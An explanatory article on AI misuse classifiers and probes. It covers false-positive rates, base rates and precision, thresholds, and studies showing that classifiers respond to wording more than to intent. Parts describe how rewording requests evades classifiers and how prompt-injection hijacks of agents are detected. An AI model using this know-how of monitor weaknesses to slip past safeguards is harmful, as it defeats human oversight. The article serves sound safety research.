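# False Positives and Evasion in AI Misuse Classifiers That Rely on Surface Features

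## What misuse classifiers do and how their errors are counted

A misuse classifier automatically judges whether a request to an AI model, or the model's answer, is dangerous. AI companies also train their models to refuse harmful requests, but this training sometimes fails, so they run classifiers alongside the models as a further safeguard. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026), a paper on Google's Gemini models, describes such monitors as standard for the most capable systems. In November 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that the company had paused the general release of new frontier models until it could improve its misuse classifiers, as Johnson reported in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (2026).

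Misuse is hard to classify because people with opposite intentions can ask an AI model the same question. A pharmacist trying to prevent a death might ask whether a toxin could kill a patient who is already taking a common medicine. Someone planning a poisoning might ask the same thing, perhaps in the same words, and the text alone would not show which of them wrote it.

The suspect in a South Korean murder case made a request close to the poisoner's. She asked ChatGPT, OpenAI's chatbot, whether a medicine could be dangerous and whether it could be fatal. Police upgraded the charges partly because of those chats, Fortune (2026) reported. The trial court later sentenced her to life imprisonment and cited the questions in its judgment, according to Financial News (2026). Investigators, who also had the deaths and her search history, treated the questions as evidence of intent, but several of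 them, taken alone, read like what a worried relative might type.

The correct verdict on a request depends partly on information outside its text. Schwarz (2026), in *The Entanglement Wall*, writes this verdict as H = h(T, I, C), where T is the text, I is the user's intent, and C is the context: the user's role, the target, and whether anyone has authorized the work. In Schwarz's example, an analyst who takes apart a malicious program during an authorized incident response and a criminal who adapts the same program for an attack may share most of their vocabulary, but the correct verdicts are opposite. A classifier normally receives only T. The pharmacist can mention the hospital, but that only adds to T, and the poisoner can write the same thing.

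Requests like these are dual-use, meaning the answer could serve a legitimate or a harmful purpose. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) gives the example of captopril, a drug for high blood pressure that scientists developed by isolating components of snake venom that make blood pressure crash. In security work, this overlap occurs daily. Penetration testers, whom companies hire to break into their own systems, do much of what real intruders do, and Anthropic says the difference is "who is doing the work, and under what authorization".

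### Where classifiers sit and what a flag sets off

An input classifier scores the request before the model answers, and an output classifier scores the answer as the model writes it. Anthropic's earlier system used both, but Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) found in *Constitutional Classifiers++* that testers could get past them because the request and the answer could each look harmless when scored separately. They replaced the pair with an exchange classifier, which scores the request, then scores the answer in light of the request, batch by batch, while the model is still writing.

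Other classifiers use the model's internal computations. As a model processes text, it produces long lists of numbers called activations. An activation probe is a simple formula, trained on labelled examples, that turns those numbers into a score for harm. The model computes the activations anyway, so running a probe takes almost no extra computation.

Developers have to screen every exchange, so an expensive classifier is hard to run on all of them. Cunningham and colleagues therefore use a probe to screen exchanges first and pass suspicious ones to a larger classifier, ita language model, whose score they combine with the probe's. In a month's trial on real traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5, the probe escalated about 5.5 percent of exchanges and the whole system marked 0.05 percent for refusal, so about 99 in 100 escalated exchanges were not marked for refusal. OpenAI says its biology safeguard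 starts with a cruder check, a fast classifier that determines only whether the content is related to biology. False positives at the first stage do little harm if that stage can only send exchanges for further review.

Misuse classifiers can check more than the user's message. According to Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable 5*, the checks cover everything the model reads, including files, search results and stored memory, so a document that someone else wrote can set off a block.

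A system can respond to a flagged request in several ways. The simplest is to refuse it. Another is fallback, in which the system sends the request to a less capable model. Anthropic does this for many biology and security requests and notifies the user of the switch. A system can also add instructions behind the scenes to steer the model's reply, as Anthropic's *Building safeguards for Claude* (2025) describes.

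Flags can also accumulate against an account. OpenAI warns that after many risky-looking requests about biology or cybersecurity, it may temporarily run extra checks on every request from an account, whatever the subject. According to OpenAI's *Cybersecurity checks*, a customer whose activity exceeds a set level can lose access to a model while OpenAI reviews that activity. If an organization has not given each of its users a separate identifier, one person's requests can cause the whole organization to lose access. Anthropic's measures include warnings and, in severe cases, account termination, and in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) it committed to notifying the US government of significant misuse patterns. A wrongly flagged pharmacist may therefore be delayed by a few seconds or lose access for a week, depending on which measure the flag triggers.

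### Surface features are a matter of degree

A surface feature is something visible in the text, such as a word, topic or format, as opposed to the user's purpose or authorization. A keyword list relies only on surface features, so it flags a toxin's name wherever the name occurs. A statistical classifier that weighs word frequencies does somewhat better, since it can learn that the name matters less next to "antidote". Sentence embeddings, which turn a passage into numbers that roughly track its meaning, can connect paraphrases that share no words. Language models used as classifiers can apply written rules to a whole conversation, so they can detect a question about avoiding detection from ten messages earlier. Anthropic goes further by condensing separate interactions into summaries and searching those for patterns that no single conversation would reveal.

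A more complex classifier does not necessarily rely less on surface features. *Faithful Latent Harm Monitors Work No Better Than the Models Own Behaviour* (2026) compared several kinds of monitor on reworded prompts, each set to match the false-positive rate of the models' own refusals, typically about 4.5 percent of harmless prompts. The word-frequency classifier caught 24 percent of the harmful prompts, a probe on the model's activations caught 31 percent, and a classifier using sentence embeddings caught 33 percent. All of them had separated harmful from harmless prompts almost perfectly when the prompts resembled their training data. The probe did modestly better than the word-frequency classifier and no better than the embedding classifier, which suggests that much of what it had learned was also tied to phrasing.

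Even a classifier that interpreted text perfectly would have only what the user chose to write. Some developers have begun to use other information as well. Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Opus 5* mentions work on "account trust signals", and OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) describes stricter limits for accounts that the company assesses as higher risk. These add a little of C to the T in Schwarz's formula, though an account's past requests are themselves mostly text.

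### Four outcomes and the rates that come from them

Suppose a classifier screens 1,000 requests about poisons, 100 of them harmful. The numbers are invented to keep the arithmetic easy.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 90 (true positives) | 10 (false negatives) | 100 |
| Harmless | 45 (false positives) | 855 (true negatives) | 900 |
| Total | 135 | 865 | 1,000 |

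Suppose a classifier screens 1,000 requests, of which 100 are harmful, and flags 90 of the harmful requests and 45 of the harmless ones. The detection rate is the share of harmful requests that it flags, here 90 percent. The false positive rate is the share of harmless requests that it flags, here 45 of 900, or 5 percent. Precision is the share of flagged requests that are harmful, here 90 of 135, or 67 percent. The base rate is the share of all requests that are harmful, here 10 percent. Precision depends on the base rate as well as on the classifier, so when misuse is much rarer than in this example, precision can be far lower even if the detection rate and false positive rate are the same.

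People often confuse these figures. "Five percent of harmless requests get blocked" and "a third of blocked requests are harmless" both describe the table above, though they sound like descriptions of two different systems.

Filling in the table requires knowing which requests were harmful, and nobody knows that for live traffic. Developers tend to publish a flag rate instead, the share of all traffic that the system refuses. Cunningham and colleagues measured a flag rate of 0.05 percent. If nearly all the traffic was harmless, the false positive rate was also low, at most about 0.05 percent. The flag rate doesn't show precision or the detection rate. It is also an average over all users, the great majority of whom never mention a pathogen or a poison, so a toxicologist's own rate could be many times higher.

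A false positive rate is hard to interpret unless one knows which harmless requests were used to measure it. Schwarz tested probes on five language models. The probes blocked few of the 250 harmless prompts in XSTest, a standard test of overblocking. Schwarz then tested the same probes, with the same settings, on 70 pairs of requests. Each pair had one harmful and one harmless request, alike in topic and form. The probes blocked between 69 and 99 percent of the harmless ones.

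### Thresholds and the safety margin

Most classifiers score each case and flag those above a threshold the developer picks. Lowering the threshold flags more harmful requests, but also more harmless ones. In the invented example, a lower threshold might flag 98 of the 100 harmful requests and 180 of the 900 harmless ones. The detection rate would rise from 90 to 98 percent, but the false positive rate would rise from 5 to 20 percent and precision would fall to 35 percent. The classifier would block eight more harmful requests and 135 more harmless ones. Whether that is an improvement depends on what the eight harmful requests could have led to, which the classifier's statistics don't measure.

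A developer can set a classifier's threshold by fixing either the share of harmful requests it should catch or the share of ordinary traffic it may refuse. Schwarz set the threshold so that the probes would catch about 95 percent of a sample of harmful requests, with no limit on false positives. For one model, that meant blocking 69 of the 70 harmless requests in the matched pairs. Even if that probe caught all 70 harmful ones, its precision would be 70 in 139, about the same as flagging everything. In their experiments, Cunningham and colleagues instead allowed their classifiers to refuse 0.1 percent of conversations in WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations, and then paid people to try to get harmful answers through. When a classifier cannot tell harmful requests from harmless ones, Schwarz's method blocks more harmless users, while a limit on refusals lets more attacks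 through.

For any one classifier, reducing false positives means missing more misuse, but a better classifier can reduce both errors. The final system in *Constitutional Classifiers++* refused 0.050 percent of real traffic, compared with 0.073 percent for its predecessor, and testers found serious vulnerabilities in it about a quarter as often per attempt.

Some developers deliberately block a band of probably harmless requests, called a safety margin, so that fewer harmful ones get through. Anthropic explains that a request then has to look very clearly safe to pass, and that it made the margin for its model Fable 5 larger than in any earlier launch. The margin also helps protect against jailbreaks, which are ways of prompting that get a model to give what its safeguards should block. A minor jailbreak may only get an attacker answers to requests within the margin, which are unlikely to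 do much harm.

A harmless request can be flagged for two reasons. In a misfire, the classifier flags something its developer meant to allow. In a deliberate block, the classifier does what the developer intended, and the developer accepts that this will affect some harmless users. The two look the same to the user. Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen* recounts that just after Fable 5's launch, the question "What is protein?" triggered a switch to a weaker model. Anthropic had deliberately launched the model with almost all biology queries blocked, so the classifier may have been working as intended, even though the result looks like a misfire.

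Both kinds are false positives by the table's definition, since the request was harmless and the classifier flagged it. Companies use the term more loosely. In one passage of its post on biology safeguards, Anthropic defines false positives as cases where a classifier fires on content outside its intended scope. By that definition, flagging a vaccine researcher's request would not be an error if the work fell inside the scope. Better training data can fix a misfire, but a deliberate block ends only when the developer narrows the scope or finds a way to learn who is asking.

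### The two claims

If classifiers rely on surface features, they should wrongly flag harmless users whose work shares words and topics with wrongdoing. Determined attackers should also be able to evade them by changing the wording of a request while keeping its purpose. A poisoner, unlike a pharmacist, has every reason to disguise a question about a toxin, so a detection rate measured on undisguised requests will overstate how well the classifier catches attackers.

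The developers concede a weak form of both claims. Anthropic writes that classifiers sometimes miss dangerous content and that users can trick them, and OpenAI warns that its checks can slow or stop legitimate work. The disagreement is over how many harmless people the classifiers stop and how much skill and time it takes to get past them. One claim can also be true without the other. A classifier that blocks an entire topic, whatever reason the user gives, relies on surface features about as much as a classifier can. It blocks the pharmacist's legitimate questions, but the poisoner can't get past it with an innocent-sounding cover story.

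## How the rarity of misuse affects the share of correct alarms

When harmless requests vastly outnumber harmful ones, a misuse classifier can be right about nearly every request and still be wrong about most of those it flags. This can happen with any classifier that sometimes flags harmless requests, whether or not it relies on surface features.

Suppose 10 out of a million exchanges with an AI model are harmful, and a classifier flags 95 percent of harmful exchanges and 0.05 percent of harmless ones. The base rate of harmful exchanges is an assumption. The false positive rate is about the share of real traffic that Constitutional Classifiers++ marked for refusal. On average, the classifier flags 9.5 harmful exchanges and about 500 harmless ones, so its precision, the share of its flags that are correct, is only 1.9 percent.

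Bayes' theorem gives the general rule. It converts the detection rate, the probability of a flag given harm, into precision, the probability of harm given a flag. Write b for the base rate, d for the detection rate and f for the false positive rate. Correctly flagged exchanges make up b × d of all traffic, and wrongly flagged ones make up (1 − b) × f. Precision is therefore:

precision = (b × d) / (b × d + (1 − b) × f)

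With a base rate this low, catching more of the harmful exchanges barely raises precision. A classifier that caught all 10 would have a precision of 2.0 percent instead of 1.9 percent. Halving the false positive rate would raise precision to 3.7 percent, but for half of all flags to be correct, the rate would have to fall to about 1 in 100,000. The base rate matters just as much. The original classifier's precision would be 66 percent if 1 exchange in 1,000 were harmful, and 0.2 percent if 1 in a million were.

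The same calculation is shorter in odds. Before any screening, the odds that an exchange is harmful are about 1 to 100,000. A flag multiplies these odds by the likelihood ratio, d/f, which is how many times more likely a harmful exchange is to be flagged than a harmless one. Here the ratio is 1,900, so the odds after a flag are 1,900 to 100,000, or about 1 to 53. A ratio of 1,900 is very strong evidence by most standards, but most flags are still false because harmful exchanges are so rare.

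### A second check helps if it makes different mistakes

Suppose the company sends every flagged exchange to a follow-up check that detects 90 percent of harmful exchanges and wrongly flags 5 percent of harmless ones. If its errors are independent of the classifier's, it flags 8.55 of the 9.5 harmful exchanges and 25 of the 500 harmless ones. Precision rises to about 25 percent, but about 1.5 of the original 10 harmful exchanges now get through, up from 0.5.

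Independence is a strong assumption, though, because the 500 harmless exchanges are the ones the classifier rated most dangerous. They may mention toxins or pathogens, for example, and another system that reads the same text may well flag them too. If the same wording leads the follow-up check to flag half of them, 250 false flags remain and precision is only 3.3 percent. The check's false positive rate could still be 5 percent on ordinary traffic, so a developer who tested it there would not notice the problem.

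Vrieze's (2016) lecture slides on psychological diagnosis, *Base Rates and Bayes' Theorem*, work through a similar case. A positive test raises the probability of a disorder from 25 to 74 percent, and a positive result on a second, independent test raises it to 98 percent. Vrieze warns that independent and valid evidence is rare, and that the correlation between two tests may differ between people with and without the disorder.

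In *Multiple-Versus Single-Index Predictors of Dangerousness, Suicide, and Other Rare Behaviors*, Vanderplas and Vanderplas take a more optimistic view, arguing that overprediction of rare events is a problem only for predictions based on a single indicator. Their example is a rule combining three variables that, at a base rate of 100 per 100,000, identifies 70 percent of the true cases and wrongly flags nobody. With no false positives, precision is 100 percent at any base rate. But if the rule wrongly flagged 1 harmless person in 1,000, its precision would be 41 percent. Several indicators can outperform one, provided they carry different information. An AI company would probably need to add evidence such as who the user is, rather than another reading of the same text.

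### From psychological tests to intrusion alarms

Psychologists analyzed this problem in the 1950s. Rosen (1954) described in *Detection of Suicidal Patients* how the rarity of suicide limits attempts to predict it, and pointed out that the same limits apply to any infrequent event. Meehl and Rosen (1955) argued in *Antecedent probability and the efficiency of psychometric signs, patterns, or cutting scores* that any test is efficient only if it produces more correct decisions than the base rates alone would.

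When a condition is uncommon, many tests that look useful are right less often than simply assuming that nobody has it. Vrieze gives figures for one scale of the MMPI, a personality questionnaire. Where 45 percent of people had the condition, the scale classified 82 percent of people correctly, while assuming that nobody had it would have been right for 55 percent. Where 16 percent had it, the scale at the same cutoff classified 74 percent correctly, while assuming that nobody had it would have been right for 84 percent.

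The classifier in the worked example fails too. A company that switched it off would make 10 errors per million exchanges, all of them misses. With the classifier on, it makes about 500. That comparison counts a delayed biology question and a missed request for help with a weapon as one error each, which is a good reason not to judge safeguards by accuracy alone. Meehl and Rosen also complained that test developers almost never reported base rates, so nobody could tell whether most tests were efficient, and that complaint applies to misuse classifiers today.

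Axelsson applied the argument to systems that watch computer networks for break-ins in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (2000). Axelsson imagined a small installation that produces a million log records a day and suffers two intrusions, each leaving traces in about 10 records, for a base rate of 2 in 100,000. Even a detector that caught every intrusion would need a false positive rate of about 1 in 100,000 for two-thirds of its alarms to be real. At a rate of 1 in 1,000, only about 2 percent would be real. The detection rate mattered much less, since lowering it from 100 to 70 percent, with false positives at 1 in 100,000, reduced the share of real alarms only from 66 to 58 percent.

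Axelsson compared these requirements with published tests. Detectors that looked for unusual behaviour had false positive rates at least ten times too high. Some detectors that checked for known attacks came close to the target, but in the largest evaluation, detection fell sharply for attacks that were new to the systems.

In Axelsson's account, the practical limit was the security officer who has to respond to alarms. Research on industrial plants suggested that most operators stop trusting an alarm if half of its alerts are false, and they may then ignore it during a real intrusion. This argument applies only partly to AI, where a system can reroute a request automatically without anyone having to respond to the alarm. False alarms can still wear down the analysts who read flagged conversations and decide whom to ban, as well as the users whose work the system keeps interrupting.

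### Detectors of hijacked AI agents

Abbasi, Núñez and Shahraki (2026), in *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents*, measured this effect in a related problem. An AI agent that reads emails or web pages can encounter instructions that an attacker planted and start following them. Detectors are used to identify this from the record of the agent's tool use. They are designed to catch hijacked agents rather than malicious users, but rarity affects the share of correct alarms in the same way.

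Their main example was a simple statistical model that combined counts of the tools the agent called with features of its behaviour, such as the number of steps, and it had an AUROC of 0.879. AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is the probability that a detector gives a randomly chosen attacked session a higher score than a randomly chosen harmless one. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. It summarizes performance over all thresholds and doesn't depend on how common attacks are, so it can be high even when precision is very low.

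At the threshold Abbasi and colleagues chose, the detector caught 77 percent of attacked sessions and flagged 19 percent of harmless ones. About half of the test sessions were attacks, so roughly four in five alerts there would be correct. If attacks made up 2 percent of sessions and the error rates stayed the same, 7.6 percent of alerts would be correct, or about 12 false alerts for every true one. At an attack rate of 0.1 percent, 0.4 percent of alerts would be correct. Abbasi and colleagues calculated these figures using Bayes' theorem and did not measure them on live traffic. In eleven earlier evaluations they reviewed, attacks or anomalies made up between 16 and 86 percent of the test samples, and none of the evaluations varied that share.

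Precision also depended on the mix of harmless sessions. The detector flagged 12 percent of ordinary harmless sessions but 39 percent of "hard negatives", harmless sessions that are easy to mistake for attacks. At a 2 percent attack rate, precision would be 0.117 if all the harmless sessions were ordinary and 0.039 if all of them were hard negatives. For a misuse classifier, a toxicologist's questions are hard negatives, which lowers precision. But misuse is presumably more common among questions about toxins than in other traffic, so precision on those questions could be higher or lower than average.

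One detector in the study appeared to avoid the problem because it had learned how the benchmark's creators generated their data. It weighed word frequencies in the session's text, had an AUROC of 0.999 and flagged none of the harmless test sessions. The token it weighted most heavily as a sign of a harmless session was "2026", which appeared in 74 percent of ordinary harmless training sessions and 5 percent of attacked ones. On a different benchmark, its AUROC was 0.520, close to guessing, and it flagged nothing at its original threshold.

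AlignmentCheck, which uses a language model to judge whether the agent's latest action pursues a goal that the user did not set, did better on that second benchmark. With Llama 3.3 70B, an open model, it reached an AUROC of 0.930, but its precision at a 2 percent attack rate would still be only 0.096. With Claude Sonnet 5.5, precision at that rate would be 0.320 on the same benchmark and 0.054 on the other. Judging actions instead of wording seems to have made the monitor more general, but it did not make false alerts rare enough.

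### When low precision is worth accepting

A precision of 2 percent sounds like an indictment, but whether it is one depends on what happens after a flag. Let p be the probability that a flagged request is harmful. Let L be the loss that acting on the flag would prevent if the request is harmful, and C the cost of acting if it is harmless. Acting prevents an average loss of p × L and imposes an average cost of (1 − p) × C. It is worthwhile when the first quantity is larger, which simplifies to:

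p > C / (C + L)

Vrieze shows that the better choice at a single base rate can reverse when the penalties for errors change, using patients with suicidal thoughts, about 1 percent of whom will die by suicide. With made-up penalties of 225 for a missed suicide and 100 for a needless hospital stay, the expected penalty per patient is 99 for hospitalizing everyone and 2.25 for hospitalizing no one. With penalties of 1,000 and 1, it is 0.99 for hospitalizing everyone and 10 for hospitalizing no one.

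The table applies the rule to three ways an AI company might respond to a flag. The costs are invented, and each response prevents a loss of 10,000 units if the request is harmful.

| Response | Cost if the request is harmless | Probability of harm needed |
|---|---|---|
| Reroute to a weaker model | 1 | 0.01% |
| Ban the account | 1,000 | 9% |
| Report the user to the police | 100,000 | 91% |

In the worked example, a single flag has a 1.9 percent chance of being correct, which is easily enough to justify a reroute but not a ban. If a follow-up check with independent errors also flags the case, the probability of misuse rises to 25 percent, enough for a ban. If the same wording often fools both systems, the probability is only 3.3 percent, too low for a ban. No probability in the example is close to the level needed for a police report.

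Anthropic defends the broad biology classifier on Fable 5 on similar grounds. Misuse in biology could be catastrophic, while a flagged user still got an answer from Opus 5, a capable model. Anthropic adds that the alternative was delaying the release by weeks or months, which would have disadvantaged all users. The argument is sound for rerouting, but it doesn't support using the same flags to ban users.

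The p in the formula is the probability that a particular request is harmful, while precision is the average of that probability over all flagged requests. A request that barely crosses the threshold is less likely to be harmful than the average flagged request. So even if a company's precision is high enough to justify bans overall, it could still be wrong to ban people whose requests barely cross the threshold.

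The other detail is L, which includes only the loss that the response itself prevents, not all the damage an attack could do. This matters because a large enough L makes the formula justify almost any response to a faint suspicion. With a loss of 100 million units instead of 10,000, a police report needs only a 0.1 percent probability of harm. If the system has already refused a request, a ban prevents only what the person would have achieved by trying again, which is little if they can easily open another account. A reroute prevents nothing if a reworded request gets through.

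False positives also add up over time. If they occurred at random, a harmless user with 1,000 exchanges would have a 39 percent chance of receiving at least one. In practice, people whose work involves dangerous subjects, such as biologists, will receive them much more often. Banning anyone after one flag would therefore remove a large share of regular users.

In *Reemphasizing Martin and Terris's (1991a) "Predicting infrequent behavior"*, the psychologists Martin and Terris accept that the base-rate argument has merit in some situations but consider it generally inappropriate in hiring, a view that Ben-Shakhar and Bar-Hillel criticized. An employer with ten applicants for one job has to turn nine away with or without a test, so a valid test can improve the choice even if most of the people it rejects would have done well. An AI company has no quota of users to refuse, so this objection doesn't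 justify automatic blocking. It does apply to human review, where a classifier with 2 percent precision is an excellent way to choose what to read. If staff can read about 510 exchanges per million, a random batch of that size would include a harmful one about once in 200 attempts, while the flagged exchanges would include 9 or 10 each time.

The response to an alarm can also vary with the evidence. *Intrusion-Detection Policies for IT Security Breaches* proposes "waiting-time policies" as a compromise between acting on every alarm, which is expensive, and ignoring alarms, which makes the detector useless.

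### How common serious misuse is

The share of correct alarms depends on the base rate of AI misuse, which nobody has reliably measured. *PreAct-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for predicting whether a series of actions will end in something unethical, uses 8 percent as the share of malicious queries in real deployments, based on two collections of chatbot conversations. At that rate, the classifier in the worked example would have a precision of 99 percent. But one of the collections, ToxicChat, covers toxicity, a much broader category than help with weapons or serious crime, and *PreAct-Bench* uses the figure only as the closest available proxy for misbehaviour by models.

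The nearest thing to a count of serious misuse came from a mistake at Anthropic. Its blocking classifiers for biological weapons did not run on its human feedback platforms from May 2025 to April 2026, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026). About 50,000 people had access and produced some 133 million exchanges. Anthropic later had Claude Sonnet 5 screen everything they wrote for harmful biological content, and it flagged 1,197 transcripts. All but 62 came from Anthropic's own teams or from people testing the safeguards on purpose. Staff read the 62 and found a handful of potentially dual-use conversations but no clearly concerning misuse.

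That suggests a very low base rate in this group, but the public's rate could differ because outside vendors had vetted these people, however loosely, and most of their conversations were short. We also don't know how many harmful conversations Sonnet 5 missed. Even if it missed none, finding no offender among 50,000 people is statistically compatible with a true rate of up to about 1 in 17,000, which would be about 6,000 people in a service with 100 million users.

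Companies also publish cases they catch. A summary by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, *Anthropic's first year of AI Threat Intelligence rewrites the attacker risk model* (2026), reports 832 accounts that Anthropic banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. McPhillips, in *Anthropic says it blocked possible attempts to use AI to develop bioweapons*, counts five biological cases in the company's September 2026 report. Both counts leave out undetected misuse, and neither is given with the total number of accounts screened. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) also describes its cases as notable and novel, not typical. The biological cases may not all be misuse. According to The New York Times' *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to build biological weapons*, Anthropic withheld names partly because it was unsure of the researchers' aims.

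A company also cannot work out the base rate from how often its classifier fires. In the worked example, all the harmful exchanges together add fewer than 10 flags to the 500 false ones. A false positive rate of 0.051 percent instead of 0.050 would add 10 more. No developer knows its false positive rate that precisely, so it could not tell whether the extra flags came from real misuse or from a slightly higher false positive rate. A company could estimate precision without the base rate by having people read a random sample of flagged exchanges, but they, like the classifier, would often have difficulty judging intent from text.

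A company without a reliable estimate of how common misuse is can still calculate how common it would have to be to justify a given response. With the invented costs in the table and the single classifier from the worked example, rerouting flagged exchanges is worthwhile if more than about 1 exchange in 19 million is harmful. The threshold rises to about 1 in 19,000 for banning accounts on a flag alone, and to about 1 in 190 for reporting users to the police. Rerouting is therefore easy to defend even when the rate of misuse is very uncertain. A ban or a police report needs evidence beyond the flag, unless serious misuse is much more common than anyone has shown.

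## Experiments on whether classifiers respond to wording or to intent

In most collections of prompts, wording and purpose are correlated. For example, people who want to build a bomb are more likely to use the word "bomb" than people who want a bread recipe. A classifier can therefore score well on such a collection by responding to either one. To find out which one it responds to, researchers have to keep a request's wording and change its purpose, or do the reverse.

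### Identity terms, dialect and alarming words

Hate-speech filters had this problem before chatbots were common. In 2018, Dixon and colleagues at Google found that a classifier trained on comments from Wikipedia's discussion pages tended to rate harmless comments as toxic if they contained words such as "gay". The word appeared in about 3 percent of the toxic training comments but only 0.5 percent of all the comments, so the classifier had learned to treat it as a sign of abuse. Adding harmless text that contained such words to the training data reduced the errors.

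Sap and colleagues reported in 2019 that classifiers trained on widely used Twitter datasets were up to twice as likely to label tweets by African Americans as offensive as tweets by others. The people who labelled the training data had shown the same tendency, so adding more data labelled in the same way would have repeated the error. When Sap and colleagues told labellers which dialect a tweet was probably written in, the labellers marked fewer tweets in African American English as offensive.

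Röttger and colleagues applied a similar idea to chatbots in XSTest. Its harmless prompts use alarming words in innocent senses, as in "How to kill a Python process", so a system that refuses them is probably reacting to vocabulary. Recent classifiers classify most of these prompts correctly. *Efficient Safety Guardrails through Latent Dual-Hypothesis Reasoning with On-Demand Trace Reconstruction* (2026) reports that LR-GUARD, a classifier trained on a different dataset, wrongly flagged 4 percent of them.

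XSTest is an easy test in one respect. Knowing how to kill a Python process doesn't help anyone plan an attack, so the right verdict on that question is the same whoever asks, whereas the right verdict on a question about a fatal drug interaction depends on who is asking.

### Swapping the content and keeping the sentence

Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *False Sense of Security*, tested activation probes on open models with 4 billion to 72 billion parameters. The probes were right more than 98 percent of the time when the test prompts came from the same datasets as the training prompts, but they caught only 0 to 43 percent of harmful prompts from a new dataset.

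For comparison, Wang and colleagues trained naive Bayes classifiers, which only count words and short phrases. These were 84 to 100 percent accurate on the original datasets, and most scored above 95 percent. Because word counts work this well on these datasets, a probe's near-perfect score on them is no evidence that it has learned anything deeper, although this doesn't prove that the probes were also just counting words.

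The next experiment separated content from phrasing. GPT-4o rewrote the harmful prompts with harmless content but the same grammar and length, so that "How to make a bomb" became "How to make a bread". The probes still flagged 63 to 92 percent of these harmless prompts. When GPT-4o rephrased the harmless versions of two datasets, the probes flagged at most 17 percent. Since the prompts were harmless both before and after rephrasing, most of the earlier flags must have come from how they were phrased.

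The rewriting may exaggerate the effect somewhat. GPT-4o was instructed to choose similar-sounding substitutes, such as "lauder clothes" for "launder money", and some of the resulting prompts may have been barely English. Rephrasing them would have removed that oddness as well as the telltale phrasing. The probes had also probably seen few harmless prompts phrased like the harmful ones, so their training did not penalize relying on phrasing.

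The models did much better when asked directly whether a prompt was harmful. Three of the smaller models classified 96.5 to 100 percent of prompts correctly on four datasets, without any training for the task. Wang and colleagues conclude that the models can recognize harm but the probes do not capture that ability. But the prompts were unaltered, and classifiers can largely sort such prompts by vocabulary, so the result is weaker evidence of understanding than it looks.

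On XSTest, the probes flagged between 40 and 80 percent of the harmless prompts. The probes in Schwarz, the matched-pair study, flagged at most 1.2 percent of the same prompts. The two studies differed in which layers they took activations from, how they combined them and how they set thresholds. A probe's sensitivity to alarming words evidently depends a good deal on how it is built.

### Leaving out a whole dataset

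Researchers usually pool several datasets, train a classifier on part of each, and test it on the rest. The classifier can then do well by recognizing which dataset a prompt came from. For example, every email in the Enron archive, a collection of real business correspondence, is labeled harmless, and every prompt in AdvBench, a list of harmful instructions, is labeled harmful. A classifier that can tell an office email from an AdvBench instruction gets both right without assessing harm.

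Fomin (2026), in *When Benchmarks Lie*, trained probes on all but one dataset, tested them on the one left out, and repeated this for each dataset. The datasets contained 105,000 prompts from 18 sources, including harmful requests, jailbreaks and instructions planted in documents. With Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model from Meta, AUROC was 0.996 under the usual method and 0.912 under this one, so the chance of ranking a harmful prompt below a harmless one rose from 0.4 to 8.8 percent.

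Across four models, AUROC fell by 8.0 to 16.5 points, so the probes lost roughly a sixth to a third of their advantage over guessing. The losses varied by dataset. The Llama probe wrongly flagged fewer than 1 percent of the Enron emails in the test when its training data included other Enron emails, but about 17 percent when it included none. When HarmBench, a standard set of harmful prompts, was left out of training, the probe caught only 43 percent of the requests in that dataset.

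It is unclear how much of the near-perfect score came from recognizing datasets. A classifier could name a prompt's source 96.6 percent of the time, and 11 of the 17 datasets in the final test were either entirely harmful or entirely harmless, so recognizing one of those 11 would be enough to label its prompts correctly. In one probe, 14 of the 50 most heavily weighted features depended on particular datasets. But removing those 14 lowered AUROC by only 0.1 points, because other features compensated, and Fomin does not claim that the 14 features caused the gap. Some of the gap may exist because the dataset left out can contain a type of attack that the others lack. Fomin also tried seven standard methods for making classifiers less dependent on their training sources, and none closed the gap.

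### Harmful and harmless requests on the same topic

A new dataset can differ from the old ones in topic, format and phrasing all at once. A matched pair contains a harmful and a harmless request on the same topic and in a similar form. The harmful request asks for something that would materially help someone cause harm, while the harmless one asks for legitimate work such as analysis, content moderation or authorized defence. Schwarz assembled 450 pairs in four separate sets, and the main test uses a set of 70. Language models drafted the requests, and Schwarz reviewed and labelled every pair by hand.

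The probes were simple. Schwarz averaged a model's activations over 100 harmful prompts from AdvBench, did the same for 100 everyday instructions, and took the difference between the averages as a direction, v. A new request with activations z gets the score

s = v · z

which is higher the further its activations lie in the harmful direction. Another 100 harmful prompts set the threshold, and nothing from the matched pairs went into the probe or the threshold.

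The broad test used 320 more AdvBench prompts and the 250 harmless XSTest prompts. The probes separated the two sets almost perfectly but did far worse on the 70 matched pairs.

| Model | AUROC, broad test | AUROC, matched pairs | Harmful requests caught | Harmless requests blocked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.998 | 0.701 | 70 of 70 | 69 of 70 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.996 | 0.751 | 69 of 70 | 69 of 70 |
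| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.999 | 0.812 | 66 of 70 | 57 of 70 |
| Mistral Small 24B | 0.997 | 0.818 | 70 of 70 | 68 of 70 |
| Qwen 2.5 32B | 0.999 | 0.860 | 66 of 70 | 48 of 70 |

The probes picked up some difference between the two requests in a pair, scoring the harmful one higher in 58 to 65 of the 70 pairs, depending on the model. But a classifier has to use the same threshold for every topic. Suppose a harmful question about nerve agents scores 14, a harmless one about nerve agents scores 12, and a harmful question about fraud scores 9. Any threshold low enough to catch the fraud question also blocks the harmless question about nerve agents.

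Moving the threshold helped only partly. When Schwarz chose new thresholds on some of the pairs and tested them on the rest, the miss rate and the false positive rate still averaged 23 to 33 percent, compared with 50 percent for guessing. More flexible classifiers trained on the same broad data tended to make the opposite error. They blocked at most 21 percent of the harmless requests but caught only 20 to 67 percent of the harmful ones. On the other three sets of pairs, the original probes blocked 47 to 100 percent of the harmless requests.

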